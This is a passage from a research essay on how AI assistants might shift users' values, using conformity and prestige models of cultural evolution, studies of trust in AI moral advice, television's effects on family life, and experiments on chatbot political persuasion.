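| Conformist (D = 0.4) | 3% | About 10% | Never |
| Conformist (D = 0.4) | 5% | Everyone | More than 80 |
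| Anticonformist (D = −0.4) | 3% | About 57% | 12 |
| Anticonformist (D = −0.4) | 5% | About 61% | 9 |

A small increase in use can therefore make a very large difference. A conformist community stays mostly as it was at 3% use, but at 5% it gives up its old view entirely after a long delay.

Once A has a majority, conformity helps it spread. With m at 5%, A takes about ten rounds to grow from 50% to 90% of a conformist population, compared with 31 where people copy in proportion. Henrich (2001), in *Cultural Transmission and the Diffusion of Innovations*, found that models with conformist copying reproduce the S-shaped curve typical of new products and practices, which spread slowly at first and then take off. An assistant could therefore be influencing users' values even if those values barely changed for several years.

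A view needs less help from the assistant if some people already hold it. At D = 0.4 and m = 3%, view A spreads to everyone if it starts above about 40%. A view held by 45% of a conformist population would therefore spread to everyone with the assistant's support, but would die out without it.

A also benefits when its rivals are divided. Denton, Liberman and Feldman (2022), in *Polychotomous traits and evolution under conformity*, extended the conformist rule to three or more variants and showed that the most common one wins even if it starts with less than half the population. If their version is applied to the assistant and everyone else is split evenly between two rival views, the threshold at D = 0.4 falls from 4.8% to about 1.6%, at least until one rival pulls ahead.

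Even at D = 1, a new view spreads to everyone if the assistant accounts for only one learning event in nine. But this figure depends on people looking at just three others. If they could see the whole population and always sided with its majority, the assistant would have to account for more than half of all learning events. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports similar tipping points in groups made up entirely of AI agents. In its mathematical model, a group can keep one opinion until the proportion of stubborn agents who hold the other passes a critical value, after which the whole group switches.

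The 4.8% figure is not a forecast. The share of messages that ask for personal advice is not m, because people also learn values from parents, films and colleagues, and an assistant can express a value while redrafting a letter. The length of a round is also uncertain. Henrich and Boyd note that it could be a month or a year instead of a generation.

### People with views of their own

The calculation leaves out people's own convictions. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) includes them in a model of a social network where an AI system edits or explains what users write to one another. Each person's opinion is a weighted average of their starting opinion and what they perceive their contacts to think. In the simplest version, the AI shifts the opinion expressed in every message part of the way towards the same fixed position. It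 acts like an "invisible neighbor" who is connected to every user and whose opinion stays the same.

Suppose opinions run from 0 to 1, and everyone starts at 0.5 and gives that starting opinion a fifth of the weight in forming later ones. If the AI moves each message a tenth of the way towards 0.8, the first message changes by only 0.03. But people then pass on opinions that have already moved, and the average settles at about 0.59, a shift nearly three times as large. It never reaches 0.8, because people keep giving weight to their starting opinions. This seems more realistic than a population that eventually gives up its old view completely, at least for adults, since children have fewer settled opinions.

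Some evidence from current systems supports the push in this model. Tsirtsis and colleagues instructed nine language models to turn human writing on 13 contested topics into social media posts without changing its meaning. In one of the study's two collections of writing, Google's Gemma 3 made posts more favourable on every topic except atheism. Models from different companies mostly shifted posts in the same direction. A model's stated opinion on a topic correlated only moderately (0.41) with the shift. The models expressed a positive opinion of atheism, for example, but tended to make other people's posts about it more negative.

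### An assistant that follows the majority

Some assistants may express whatever most people already think. Suppose an assistant always voices the current majority view, and people copy one another without giving the majority extra weight. If 60% hold view A and people learn from the assistant 5% of the time, A reaches about 80% in 14 rounds. The population behaves as if its members had a conformist bias, even though none of them do.

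The effect is especially strong when opinion is almost evenly divided. If 51% hold A, this assistant raises that share by about 2.5 percentage points in the next round. Under the original rule, the share would rise by only half a point, even if people always sided with the majority of the three they see.

An assistant could come to side with the majority without anyone intending it. If 70% of raters prefer one answer to a dilemma and a company trains its assistant to give the preferred answer, every user gets the answer those raters chose. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* found that leading assistants usually give the majority's moral verdict. Language models also tend to follow a majority of other models. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* describes an experiment that placed GPT, Claude and Llama models in groups, starting with groups of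 50. Each model held one of two opinions, represented by random letters so that neither was inherently appealing, and the models tended to adopt the more common one. But following other AI agents is different from reflecting what human users think.

If the assistant instead expressed A to 60% of users and B to the other 40%, it would not change the shares on average, because consulting it would be like asking one more person picked at random. *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (2025) describes AI systems as learning from the entire population at once, but a system can learn from everyone and still give everyone the same answer. To keep the shares unchanged, an assistant's answers would have to preserve the variety in what it learned.

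The effect also depends on whose majority view the assistant expresses. Suppose 60% of people in one town and 40% in another hold A, and an assistant accounts for 5% of learning in both. If it expresses each town's own majority view, people within each town become more alike, but the gap between the towns grows from 20 percentage points to about 61 in 14 rounds. If it expresses A in both towns, the gap shrinks to about 10. The audits of advice across countries suggest that current assistants are closer to the second case, because their individualist lean varied little from one country to another.

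Many values come in degrees, such as how far a career should outweigh living near a partner. Earlier models assumed that conformists move towards the average position. *Conformity to continuous and discrete ordered traits* (Heinrich Mora, Denton and colleagues, 2025) instead measures a position's popularity by how close it is to other people's positions, and finds that conformity can then lead to many different distributions, which need not centre on the original average. *Conformity to popular, not average, opinions* (Denton, Feldman and Johannemann, 2026) reports that a preference for clusters of common positions often fits data on human decisions better than a preference for the average.

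If half the users in a country are at 1 on a ten-point scale and half are at 9, an assistant that recommends 5 takes a position nobody holds. People drawn to the average would like it, but those drawn to clusters would treat it as an outside view, and the assistant would have to overcome their resistance.

### People who avoid the majority

Anticonformists resist an assistant differently from conformists. In the table, they adopt the new value fastest, because it is rare, and then become less inclined to adopt it as it spreads. An assistant could therefore influence them easily, but with D = −0.4 it would need to account for about 29% of all learning events to spread A to everyone.

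Their behaviour can also be much less orderly than the table suggests. Denton, Ram and colleagues showed that when people look at more than three others, strong anticonformity can make a view's share rise and fall in regular cycles or fluctuate chaotically. According to *A model of anonymous influence with anti-conformist agents* (2019), a small number of anticonformists can, under certain conditions, lead a large conformist majority to reverse its opinion.

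Denton, Liberman and Feldman cite some evidence that people behave this way. When researchers asked children which of two pictures had more dots, young children tended to go against other people's answers, while older children conformed. The turnover of popular baby names in recent years also fits anticonformity, perhaps because parents avoid names they keep hearing. It is less clear whether people avoid a moral view because it has become common, since a parent who wants an unusual name for her daughter may still want ordinary views about honesty.

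### Do people copy the majority disproportionately?

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch showed that people often go along with a majority that behaves in an unexpected way. But *Frequency of Behavior Witnessed and Conformity in an Everyday Social Context* points out that Boyd and Richerson's model requires a stronger kind of conformity. If 70% of people hold a view, a learner must adopt it with a probability above 70%. A probability of exactly 70% would, on average, leave the majority's share unchanged.

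Researchers usually look for conformity in data on whole groups by plotting the probability of adopting a behaviour against its share of the population. Conformity produces an S-shaped curve, in which people adopt rare behaviours less often than their share would predict and common ones more often. Acerbi, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2016), in *Conformity cannot be identified based on population-level signatures*, produced such curves in simulations without any conformists. The curves appeared when everyone had a built-in preference for the same behaviour, and also when a population of 100 copied only from the same five individuals. A large majority is more likely to arise by chance among five individuals than among 100, so the behaviour most of the five have spreads faster than its share of the whole population would predict.

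In *Sigmoidal Acquisition Curves Are Good Indicators of Conformist Transmission*, Smaldino, Aplin and Farine (2018) reran the simulations. The curve produced by a shared preference disappeared when they no longer started every run from an even split. The curve produced by copying the same few individuals remained, but it appeared reliably only in groups of up to 100 with five or fewer individuals to copy. They argue that researchers can usually notice when everyone copies the same few individuals. This is harder to notice with assistants because the conversations are private. If users' views grew more uniform, someone who saw only how many people held each view might mistake reliance on the same few assistants for a habit of following the majority.

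The reply defends the S-shaped curve better than it answers a second objection, that people may rarely conform outside the laboratory. Acerbi and colleagues accept that some laboratory experiments found true conformist copying, but participants in those experiments could see on a screen exactly how many others had chosen each option. Researchers who looked for the effect in everyday settings mostly failed to find it. Children also stopped following the majority when a minority seemed to know more. An assistant that tells users what percentage of people hold each view would recreate the laboratory conditions in which people do conform.

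Experiments may also understate conformity, because most offer two options, while people choosing how to live usually have more. Denton, Liberman and Feldman describe an experiment in which people judged which of several lines was longest, and conformed more strongly as the number of lines increased. A choice with a 40% share looks unpopular when there are two options, but when there are six, that share is far above what chance would produce.

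*Evidence for Weak or Linear Conformity but Not for Hyper-Conformity* reports an experiment in an everyday setting, where people copied a choice roughly in proportion to how common it was, or more weakly. Participants saw cards that others had filled in and could write or draw on their own. They slightly preferred writing. The paper predicts that this slight preference, combined with ordinary copying, would turn a display of nothing but drawings into about 80% writing if each session's cards served as examples for the next.

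An assistant's consistent lean could have the same effect as that slight preference. So if the sceptics are right about conformity, assistants are more of a concern, because a population with D close to 0 has no threshold to protect it, and even rare consultations would slowly move it in the assistant's direction.

### Does an assistant count as one voice or as many?

The thresholds so far assume that a user who consults the assistant adopts its answer. Users probably more often weigh it against what they hear from people. If the assistant takes the place of one of the three people in some learning events, and D is still 0.4, the threshold rises from 4.8% to nearly 15% of learning events, because the two people usually outvote the assistant when its view is rare. If users give the assistant's answer as much weight as two people's, so that it counts as a majority, the threshold is only about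 5.9%, close to the 4.8% for users who always adopt its answer.

Biologists who study conformity in animals have argued over whether to count how many individuals perform a behaviour or how many times a learner sees it. Smaldino and colleagues note that a reanalysis of data on great tits that had learned to open a puzzle box gave the same result either way. The two counts differ much more for assistants. Someone who asks ChatGPT about her relationship 20 times gets 20 answers from one source. If she also asks Claude and Gemini, she seems to have three sources, but assistants from different companies express nearly the same mixture of values on everyday dilemmas. A friend who repeats an assistant's advice also seems like an independent source.

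*Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) argues that users can easily take an assistant's answers as neutral reason or scientific consensus. Assistants write like encyclopedias, refer to "studies" and present their answers as summaries of existing views. They also lack the visible signs of race, gender and class that remind people a human adviser speaks from one position. This could plausibly explain why users would treat one assistant's answer as the view of many people, but the argument doesn't measure whether they do. Users might also follow an assistant because they think it knows more than they do, which would be closer to prestige than to conformity.

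*The Evolution of Facultative Conformity Based on Similarity* (Efferson, Lalive and colleagues, 2016) argues that copying the majority benefits a learner only when the same behaviour is best for her and for the people she copies. In the paper's model, learners sometimes evolve to adjust how much they conform to how similar others seem. By this reasoning, users have a reason to discount an assistant's answer, because it has no partner, parents or career. But if a user thinks of the assistant as reporting what worked for thousands of people like her, she may give its answer as much weight as she would give a majority's.

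Agreement among several AI agents seems to influence people the way a majority does, at least on questions of fact. In the experiment in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people changed their opinions fastest and furthest when most of the agents agreed. On factual questions, their opinions moved about 0.7 to 1.1 standard deviations more than when agreement built up gradually. They relied less on the agents' agreement when expressing preferences. So if three assistants agreed, they might do more to change someone's estimate of how often long-distance relationships fail than her view of how much a career should matter.

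## What happens when people copy a prestigious source, and is an assistant one?

Suppose the woman with the job offer has used the same assistant for a year. It has fixed her spreadsheets and found a mistake in her tax return, and most of her colleagues use it too. When she asks it about her relationship, she may give its answer more weight than a stranger's, whether or not most people would agree with it. This would be prestige-biased transmission, which means preferring to learn from those whom others respect, attend to and copy.

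Prestige could make an assistant far more influential than one ordinary source among many. But the theory of prestige describes admired people, and some of its assumptions fit assistants poorly.

### How skill turns into prestige

Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White's *The evolution of prestige* (2001) gives the standard account of why people copy prestigious individuals. A young hunter does better by copying the best hunter than by copying someone at random, but the best hunter has little reason to let a beginner follow him. Learners therefore offer him respect and favours in return for access. Henrich and Gil-White call this freely conferred deference and contrast it with dominance, where people submit out of fear. Once deference is common, a newcomer who knows nothing about hunting can see who receives it and copy that person.

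The theory also predicts that influence will spread beyond the original skill. In *Prestige-biased social learning*, a review of the evidence, Jiménez and Mesoudi (2019) explain that a learner often can't tell whether a hunter succeeds because of his bow, his tracking, how well he sleeps or the charm he wears. Someone who copies everything picks up the useful habits along with some useless ones. This might be why people listen to famous actors on subjects unrelated to acting.

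An assistant has no marriage, career or daily habits to copy, so a user can only copy what it recommends. If its skill with spreadsheets makes a user trust its relationship advice, that is probably because the user thinks it is generally knowledgeable, not because they are imitating someone successful.

Assistants also differ from prestigious people in how many learners can reach them. A respected hunter can teach only a few people, so learners usually start with whoever is easy to reach. Jiménez and Mesoudi describe a study in Fiji in which women had learned food taboos for pregnancy mostly from older female relatives, and almost a quarter said they had learned them from a respected "wise woman". An assistant is as easy to reach as a relative and can answer millions of people at once. If it has prestige, nothing in the theory limits how many people can learn from it.

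### A model of copying whoever others copy

Researchers distinguish two kinds of evidence that someone is worth copying. First-order cues belong to the person, such as a job title, expensive clothes or a confident manner. Second-order cues come from how other people treat that person, such as how often they watch or copy them. Assistants have both, since they write fluently and confidently and are well known to have many users. Jiménez and Mesoudi point out that confidence is much easier to fake than other people's attention.

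Egozi and Ram (2024), in *Prestige bias in cultural evolutionary dynamics*, modelled the second kind of cue. In each generation, N newcomers choose one person each from the previous generation to copy, and they choose one after another. The chance that a newcomer picks a particular person is proportional to

α × (that person's success) + (1−α) × (number of newcomers who have already copied that person)

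The number α is the weight newcomers give to success. At α = 1 they look only at success, and as α gets closer to 0 they rely more on one another's choices.

Suppose Ann and Beth are equally successful, each with a score of 1, and α is 0.5. The first newcomer is equally likely to copy either of them. If she picks Ann, Ann's total rises to 1 while Beth's stays at 0.5, so the second newcomer picks Ann with probability 2/3. If he does, the third picks her with probability 3/4. Ann may end up with nearly all the followers even though she was no better than Beth.

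Averaged over many runs, Ann and Beth still get the same number of followers. Prestige in this model favours no particular view, but it makes the outcome depend much more on luck. Egozi and Ram show that success acts like natural selection in genetics, and prestige acts like genetic drift, the random change that is strongest in small populations. A population of N people who rely on prestige changes as if it had only αN + (1−α) members. With 1,000 people and α = 0.01, it changes as if it had about 11.

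Good ideas are more likely to be lost when the effective population is small. Suppose one person in a population of 1,000 discovers a variant with a success advantage of half a percent. By Egozi and Ram's formula, the variant has about a 1% chance of eventually spreading to everyone if people judge only by success. At α = 0.01 the chance is about 0.1%, hardly better than for a variant with no advantage. Variants that do take over spread faster when prestige has a strong influence.

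Relying on others can still be sensible. When Egozi and Ram let each newcomer choose the best weight to give prestige, those who chose late relied mostly on prestige and ended up much closer to the best variant, because earlier newcomers had already judged success. Someone who starts using an assistant in 2026 might reason the same way, provided earlier users could tell whether its advice was good.

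The model replaces its role models every generation, so the view that benefits from extra copying varies by chance. It leaves out a source that stays in place, as an assistant does. If an assistant's default values lean one way, the extra copying will favour the same values every time.

A company can also change its assistant. In *Formalising prestige bias*, Nakata, Masumi and Toya (2024) simulated 100 agents who each held one of two variants and occasionally switched at random. In one version, ten agents had a fixed prestige ten times everyone else's. In the other, an agent's prestige depended on how often others had already chosen to copy it, and a very few agents came to dominate. When random switching was frequent, neither variant stayed dominant for long in the first version. In the second, one variant usually prevailed, but it could lose its position abruptly when a heavily copied agent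 switched. In the most extreme runs, more than 80% of the population switched in a single step.

So heavy reliance on one source can make a population both uniform and unstable. An update to a widely used assistant could in principle work like one of those switches, although people don't replace their values as readily as simulated agents do.

### One source and many learners

Many people might learn from the same source because it is prestigious, but they might also do so because they attend the same school or follow the same broadcast, whether or not they admire the teacher or presenter. Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman, who founded the mathematical study of cultural evolution in the 1970s, compared this one-to-many transmission with learning from parents. When children learn only from their own parents, each family passes on its own variant, so the population changes slowly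 and stays varied. When one person teaches many, the group can change very fast, and its members become more alike.

For example, suppose half the families in a village believe that careers come first. In each generation, 40% of the children adopt the view of a teacher who holds this belief, and the rest adopt their parents' view. The belief rises from 50% to 70% in one generation and to 82% in the next. A neighbouring village whose teacher believes the opposite will move just as fast in the other direction. One-to-many transmission therefore makes people within a group more similar but can keep groups different if they have different teachers. If both villages consult the same assistant, they lose this source of difference.

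The effective number of cultural models measures how concentrated learning is. If w is the share of all copying that goes to one source, the effective number is 1/Σw², which means squaring every source's share, adding up the squares and dividing 1 by the total. The sum of squares is the chance that two randomly chosen learners copied the same source. (Egozi and Ram's effective population of 11 has the same meaning when everyone is equally successful, since any two newcomers then have a 1 in 11 chance of having copied the same person.)

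If people copy each of 1,000 others equally often, the effective number is 1,000. Suppose instead that one assistant accounts for 20% of the copying and the 1,000 people share the rest equally. The assistant contributes 0.2², or 0.04, to the sum of squared shares, while the people contribute only 0.00064 in total. The effective number falls to about 25. The table gives the results for other shares. These figures are illustrative and not estimated from data.

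| Assistant's share of copying | Effective number with 1,000 people | Effective number with a million people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 926 | About 9,900 |
| 5% | 294 | 400 |
| 20% | 25 | 25 |
| 50% | 4 | 4 |

Once the assistant accounts for a substantial share of the copying, a large population gives almost no protection. The square of the assistant's share dominates the sum, so it makes hardly any difference whether the remaining copying is spread over a thousand people or a million.

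Competition between assistants reduces concentration only if the assistants differ. If three assistants split the 20% equally, the effective number rises from 25 to about 72. But assistants from different companies chose nearly the same mixture of values on everyday dilemmas, and to the extent that they match, they count as one source. The calculation can also overstate concentration. An assistant that gives half its users one answer and half the opposite answer works like two sources, which would raise the number to about 48. It can understate concentration too, because it counts the thousand people as independent when some of them will be repeating what the assistant told them.

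The outcome depends on the assistant's share of the influence on people's values, which nobody has measured. That share depends on how often people ask assistants about how to live and how much weight they give the answers, and prestige could increase both.

### When do people rely on prestige?

The evidence that people copy prestigious people is mixed. Jiménez and Mesoudi report that preschool children were more likely to share an adult's preferences if they had seen bystanders paying attention to that adult. A later experiment with a puzzle box found no such effect. Descriptions of small-scale societies often mention deference to skilled people but contain little evidence that others copy them, perhaps because earlier anthropologists weren't looking for it.

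Brand, Heap and colleagues (2020), in *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige in an online social learning task*, tested when adults use prestige to decide whom to copy. They put 269 people into groups of up to ten for a 100-question quiz, in which players could answer for themselves or copy someone else in the group. During the first 40 questions, some groups chose whom to copy by looking at scores, while others saw only random ID numbers. For the last 60 questions, they could find out how often each player had been copied earlier.

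When the earlier copying had been based on scores, players clearly preferred seeing how often others had been copied to seeing ID numbers, and those who looked nearly always copied the most-copied person. The preference was weaker, and could have been due to chance, when the earlier copying had been based on random numbers. Players who could still see scores preferred those. People thus relied on prestige mainly when it reflected success and they couldn't observe success directly. About 30% of those who finished never copied anyone.

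Values meet only one of these conditions. The woman can't observe whether an assistant gives good advice about relationships, which is when prestige should matter most. But earlier users couldn't observe it either, and unlike the quiz players, they had no scores to guide their first choices. The assistant's popularity is therefore weak evidence that its moral advice is good, though it is some evidence of its skill with spreadsheets.

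It is therefore crucial whether trust carries over from one subject to another, and on balance the evidence suggests it doesn't. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* (Derex, Edmiston and colleagues, 2024) reports that people prefer to learn from someone whose prestige comes from the same subject. When Brand and colleagues asked clubs in Cornwall to nominate a member for a bonus quiz round, they chose the member with the best quiz score over the most respected one. Among the Tsimane of Bolivia, good hunters earned respect but had no extra influence when the community settled disputes. In Fijian villages, however, people who seemed successful in one area, such as fishing, were also more likely to attract learners in other areas.

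Assistants may be an exception because their skill isn't confined to one subject. A hunter who gives legal advice is obviously outside his field, but an assistant answers questions about law, medicine and grief in the same assured tone, so users can't easily see where its competence ends.

### Do people trust assistants about right and wrong?

People who don't know where moral advice comes from often prefer the AI's. In an early test, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) had 299 American adults rate moral evaluations by GPT-4 and by undergraduates without saying which were which (*Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*). GPT-4's evaluations were rated higher, but a comparison with undergraduates didn't show that it could compete with an expert. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply, attributes GPT-4's advantage to writing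 style.

*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) makes a harder comparison, between GPT-4o and the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in the New York Times. The Decoder reports that 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and found GPT-4o's more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, with no significant difference in nuance.

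People chose an AI's advice less often when they knew its source. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) describes an experiment that used 20 dilemmas from the same column and randomly divided 642 people into three groups. One group saw only the dilemmas and said whether they would rather have advice from a human expert or an AI such as ChatGPT. They chose the AI 27% of the time. A second group read labelled advice from both GPT-4 and Appiah, and chose GPT-4's 47% of the time. The third group read the advice without labels and chose GPT-4's 54% of the time.

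The rise from 27% to 47% is hard to interpret because the question changed. The people who saw no advice said which source they would prefer, while the others said which piece of advice was more useful. A person can find an AI's answer useful and still want to talk to a human. The comparison between labelled and unlabelled advice is easier to interpret, and it suggests that the label "AI" reduces the share of people who choose the AI's advice by about seven percentage points. So an assistant's reputation seems to count slightly against it on moral questions.

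An assistant's advice can still influence people. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) used everyday dilemmas, such as whether to break a promise to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 when a stranger offers $300. In the first experiment, GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but half the participants believed it came from a man with a PhD in philosophy. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than ChatGPT. Yet whether the advice was selfish or generous made just as much difference to their answers when they thought it came from ChatGPT as when they thought it came from the philosopher.

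The second experiment tested whether people would follow an AI's advice less after it had given them bad answers. Participants first asked an AI for advice on problems of their choice. For half of them, the researchers had instructed it to give useless answers, and it told one person with lazy teammates to try interpretive dance and buy three kinds of potted plant. Participants rated this version far lower. But when it then gave sensible-sounding advice on the laptop or a similar dilemma, they followed it about as much as others followed the competent version. The estimate slightly favoured the useless version, but the difference was well within what chance could produce.

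In the third experiment, an AI recommended the selfish option with good reasons, with no reasons or with absurd ones, such as that laptops might become sentient and feel undervalued. Good reasons persuaded people no more than a bare recommendation followed by a summary of the dilemma. Across these two groups, answers moved about 8 points towards the selfish option on a 100-point scale. Absurd reasons pushed people the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people judge each reply separately and follow it if it seems good enough.

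If the AI's prestige had been persuading people, its potted-plant advice should have ruined its influence. However, the participants had encountered it only minutes earlier, and the answer did not affect their own lives. Someone who has relied on an assistant for years might react very differently. Still, the experiments suggest that an assistant can influence moral judgments without much prestige. Prestige may matter more when someone decides whether to ask an assistant or a friend. If so, it would lead people to consult assistants more often without much changing the effect of each answer.

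An assistant does seem to lose influence when people think it favours the other party. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), DiGiuseppe and Robison showed some people a short message implying that ChatGPT was biased towards the opposing party. A conversation with ChatGPT then did 28% less to correct their mistaken beliefs than it did for people who had seen a neutral message. Most of the effect still remained, and the study measured beliefs, not values. People may be more forgiving of an adviser who seems incompetent than of one who seems to be on the other side, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

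If partisans come to see an assistant as belonging to the other party, they may discount its answers or switch to another. Each side would then copy the assistants it respects, as villages with different teachers copy their own. Views could become more uniform within each side while the two sides continued to differ.

### Can people keep an idea that came from a machine?

An AI's influence would matter less if it disappeared as soon as people stopped consulting it. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether it lasts in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, using a puzzle that people nearly always get wrong. Players made ten moves through a network of links worth between −50 and 400 points. The best strategy was to accept three early losses to reach the 400-point links, but most people avoid losses and settle for smaller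 gains.

The researchers formed 30 populations, each with five successive generations of eight players. In half of them, three of the eight players in the first generation were AI programs that had practised on 1,000 networks and found the best strategy. The other half were entirely human. From the second generation on, each player saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation, chose one and watched that player's moves. Players knew that some of the others might be machines, but not which ones.

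In 14 of the 15 all-human populations, nobody found the strategy. In the populations that started with machines, 90% of second-generation players chose to learn from one. Nine of these 15 populations still had the strategy in the final generation, three generations after anyone had watched a machine. Many players could also explain it in their own words. In the other six populations, people learned the strategy and later lost it. On average, the populations that started with machines outscored the all-human ones by about 405 points in the second generation and 229 in the fifth.

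People can therefore preserve an idea from a machine long after the machine has gone. But the participants were copying success rather than prestige, because they could see everyone's scores and chose the best player on offer about 87% of the time. In the researchers' simulations, good strategies failed to spread or survive when agents couldn't reliably tell who was doing well. People don't get scores for values, such as how much weight to give a career, so the experiment is better evidence about techniques than about values. A value would need something else to sustain it, such as approval from friends or continued use of the assistant.

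### What television did to family life

Television is a useful comparison because it changed family life without giving anyone a score. From the 1960s, the Brazilian network Globo gradually extended its signal across the country, and its evening soap operas attracted huge audiences. In soap operas broadcast between 1965 and 1999, 72% of the main female characters aged 50 or under had no children and 21% had only one. Brazilian women had about six children each in 1960.

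In *Soap Operas and Fertility*, Eliana La Ferrara, Alberto Chong and Suzanne Duryea (2012) compared areas that received Globo's signal in different years. They estimated that its arrival reduced a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year by about 0.5 percentage points, or 5% of the average, roughly the difference associated with 1.6 more years of schooling. The effect was strongest among poorer women. Parents in areas with the signal were also much more likely to name their children after characters in that year's soap operas, which suggests that viewers were copying the characters and not just staying up later to watch.

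In *The Power of TV* (2009), Robert Jensen and Emily Oster found faster changes in India. They followed women in 180 villages from 2001 to 2003, 21 of which gained cable television in that time. After cable arrived, women became less accepting of domestic violence, expressed a weaker preference for sons and reported more say in household decisions. The changes appeared within about a year and closed between 45% and 70% of the gap between rural and urban attitudes. Some women may just have learned which answers sounded modern, but births also fell, which is harder to explain that way.

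Neither study was a randomized experiment, and places that received television early may have differed in other ways. Jensen and Oster checked whether the villages that gained cable had already been changing faster and found no sign of it. Both studies make it plausible that a single source can change what people want from family life within a few years, even without arguing for anything.

The Indian result is also a case of convergence, since rural women moved closer to urban women. It doesn't show whether women within a village became more alike.

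These numbers don't apply directly to assistants. Soap operas let viewers follow the same families every evening for months, and neighbours could discuss an episode they had all seen. An assistant offers no characters to admire, and its conversations are private. But it can respond to a user's own situation while she is making a decision, which a soap opera cannot do. The Indian villages also had few other ways to see city life, whereas most people who consult an assistant already have television, the internet and friends who disagree with it.

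## How far do conversations with assistants change political opinions?

Globo's soap operas affected how many children Brazilians had without arguing for smaller families. Most research on AI persuasion has instead tested chatbots instructed to change someone's mind about a policy or a candidate. Political opinions are attitudes, so they can change while a person's value priorities stay the same. But researchers have measured persuasion most carefully in politics, and the results give an idea of how much a conversation can change someone's views.

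### Single conversations

This line of research took off with conspiracy theories, which had a reputation for resisting argument. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in *Science* that conversations with a language model durably reduced people's belief in them. A later study, described in ADL's *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, found the same result for antisemitic theories, and its participants also came to view Jews more favourably. By November 2026 the AI Trials Observatory, a running review of randomized trials, had pooled nine trials on conspiracy beliefs. The average reduction was 0.45 standard deviations, according to *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). After a reduction of that size, someone who started in the middle of a group would believe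 the theory less strongly than about two-thirds of it.

For opinions on policy, the largest experiments are British. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes with a chatbot that argued one side, and then rated it again. On average they ended up 9.4 points closer to the chatbot's side than people who had no such conversation. Those who had disagreed at the outset moved 15.2 points. When the researchers went back a month later to people who had talked with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained. (The preprint counts 76,977 participants. A summary of the journal version, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*,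 gives 42,357, so the larger figure probably counts some people more than once.)

Opinions of well-known candidates moved less. For *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) ran experiments around national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, and found larger effects than video adverts usually have. In the American experiment, described in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, more than 2,300 people talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that supported either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. The pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris voters almost 4 points out of 100 towards Trump, and the pro-Harris chatbot moved Trump voters about 2.3 points towards Harris. A chatbot that argued for a person's own candidate had little effect. The effects were weaker a month later but had not disappeared.

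Some experiments have measured what people do, because telling a researcher that one agrees with a policy takes little effort. *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers* (Faisal, 2026) reports a British study of 14,779 adults in which one conversation of about ten minutes raised the share who signed a real petition from about 21% to 40%. The figures probably come from *AI can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026). Signing a petition is a small act, and these people had just spent ten minutes on its subject, but the effect is too large to dismiss as politeness towards the researchers.

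A chatbot can also take a side without persuading anyone. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 Americans discussed an issue of their choice with a chatbot that posed as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them. Participants' own positions did not measurably change. But when the chatbot posed as a member of the other party and agreed with them, they came away feeling warmer towards that party and thinking its views were much closer to their own. Nearly all these effects had disappeared when the researchers surveyed them again at least four weeks later. An assistant that changed people's impression of what others think could still influence them indirectly, because people who follow the majority rely on their impression of what it thinks.

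### Why the conversations work

The amount of information in a conversation seems to affect persuasion most. Hackenburg and colleagues gave their chatbots one of eight instructions. Chatbots told to supply facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for those simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Across all eight instructions, each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Adapting the argument to what the researchers knew about the person added less than half a point.

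Two other methods, moral reframing and deep canvassing, did worse than the plain instruction. Moral reframing recasts an argument in terms of the listener's own moral values. In deep canvassing, the persuader asks about the listener's experiences and listens without judging. If facts work better than appeals to values, people's opinions probably changed mainly because their factual beliefs did. These experiments are therefore poor evidence that assistants change what people care about.

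Models can supply information faster than any person. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared them with champion debaters and professional canvassers. Tadepalli's *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) reports that, over nearly 20,000 conversations, the models moved people's views about 5 points more than the experts did and got them to give more real money to charity. A Chinese commentary on the research, 虎嗅网's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), reports that the advantage disappeared when researchers limited the length and speed of the models' replies.

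It is less clear how much the back-and-forth adds. Hackenburg and colleagues found conversations 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. But *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive or personally tailored messages over a generic one. Perhaps a conversation helps mainly because the model can make more claims.

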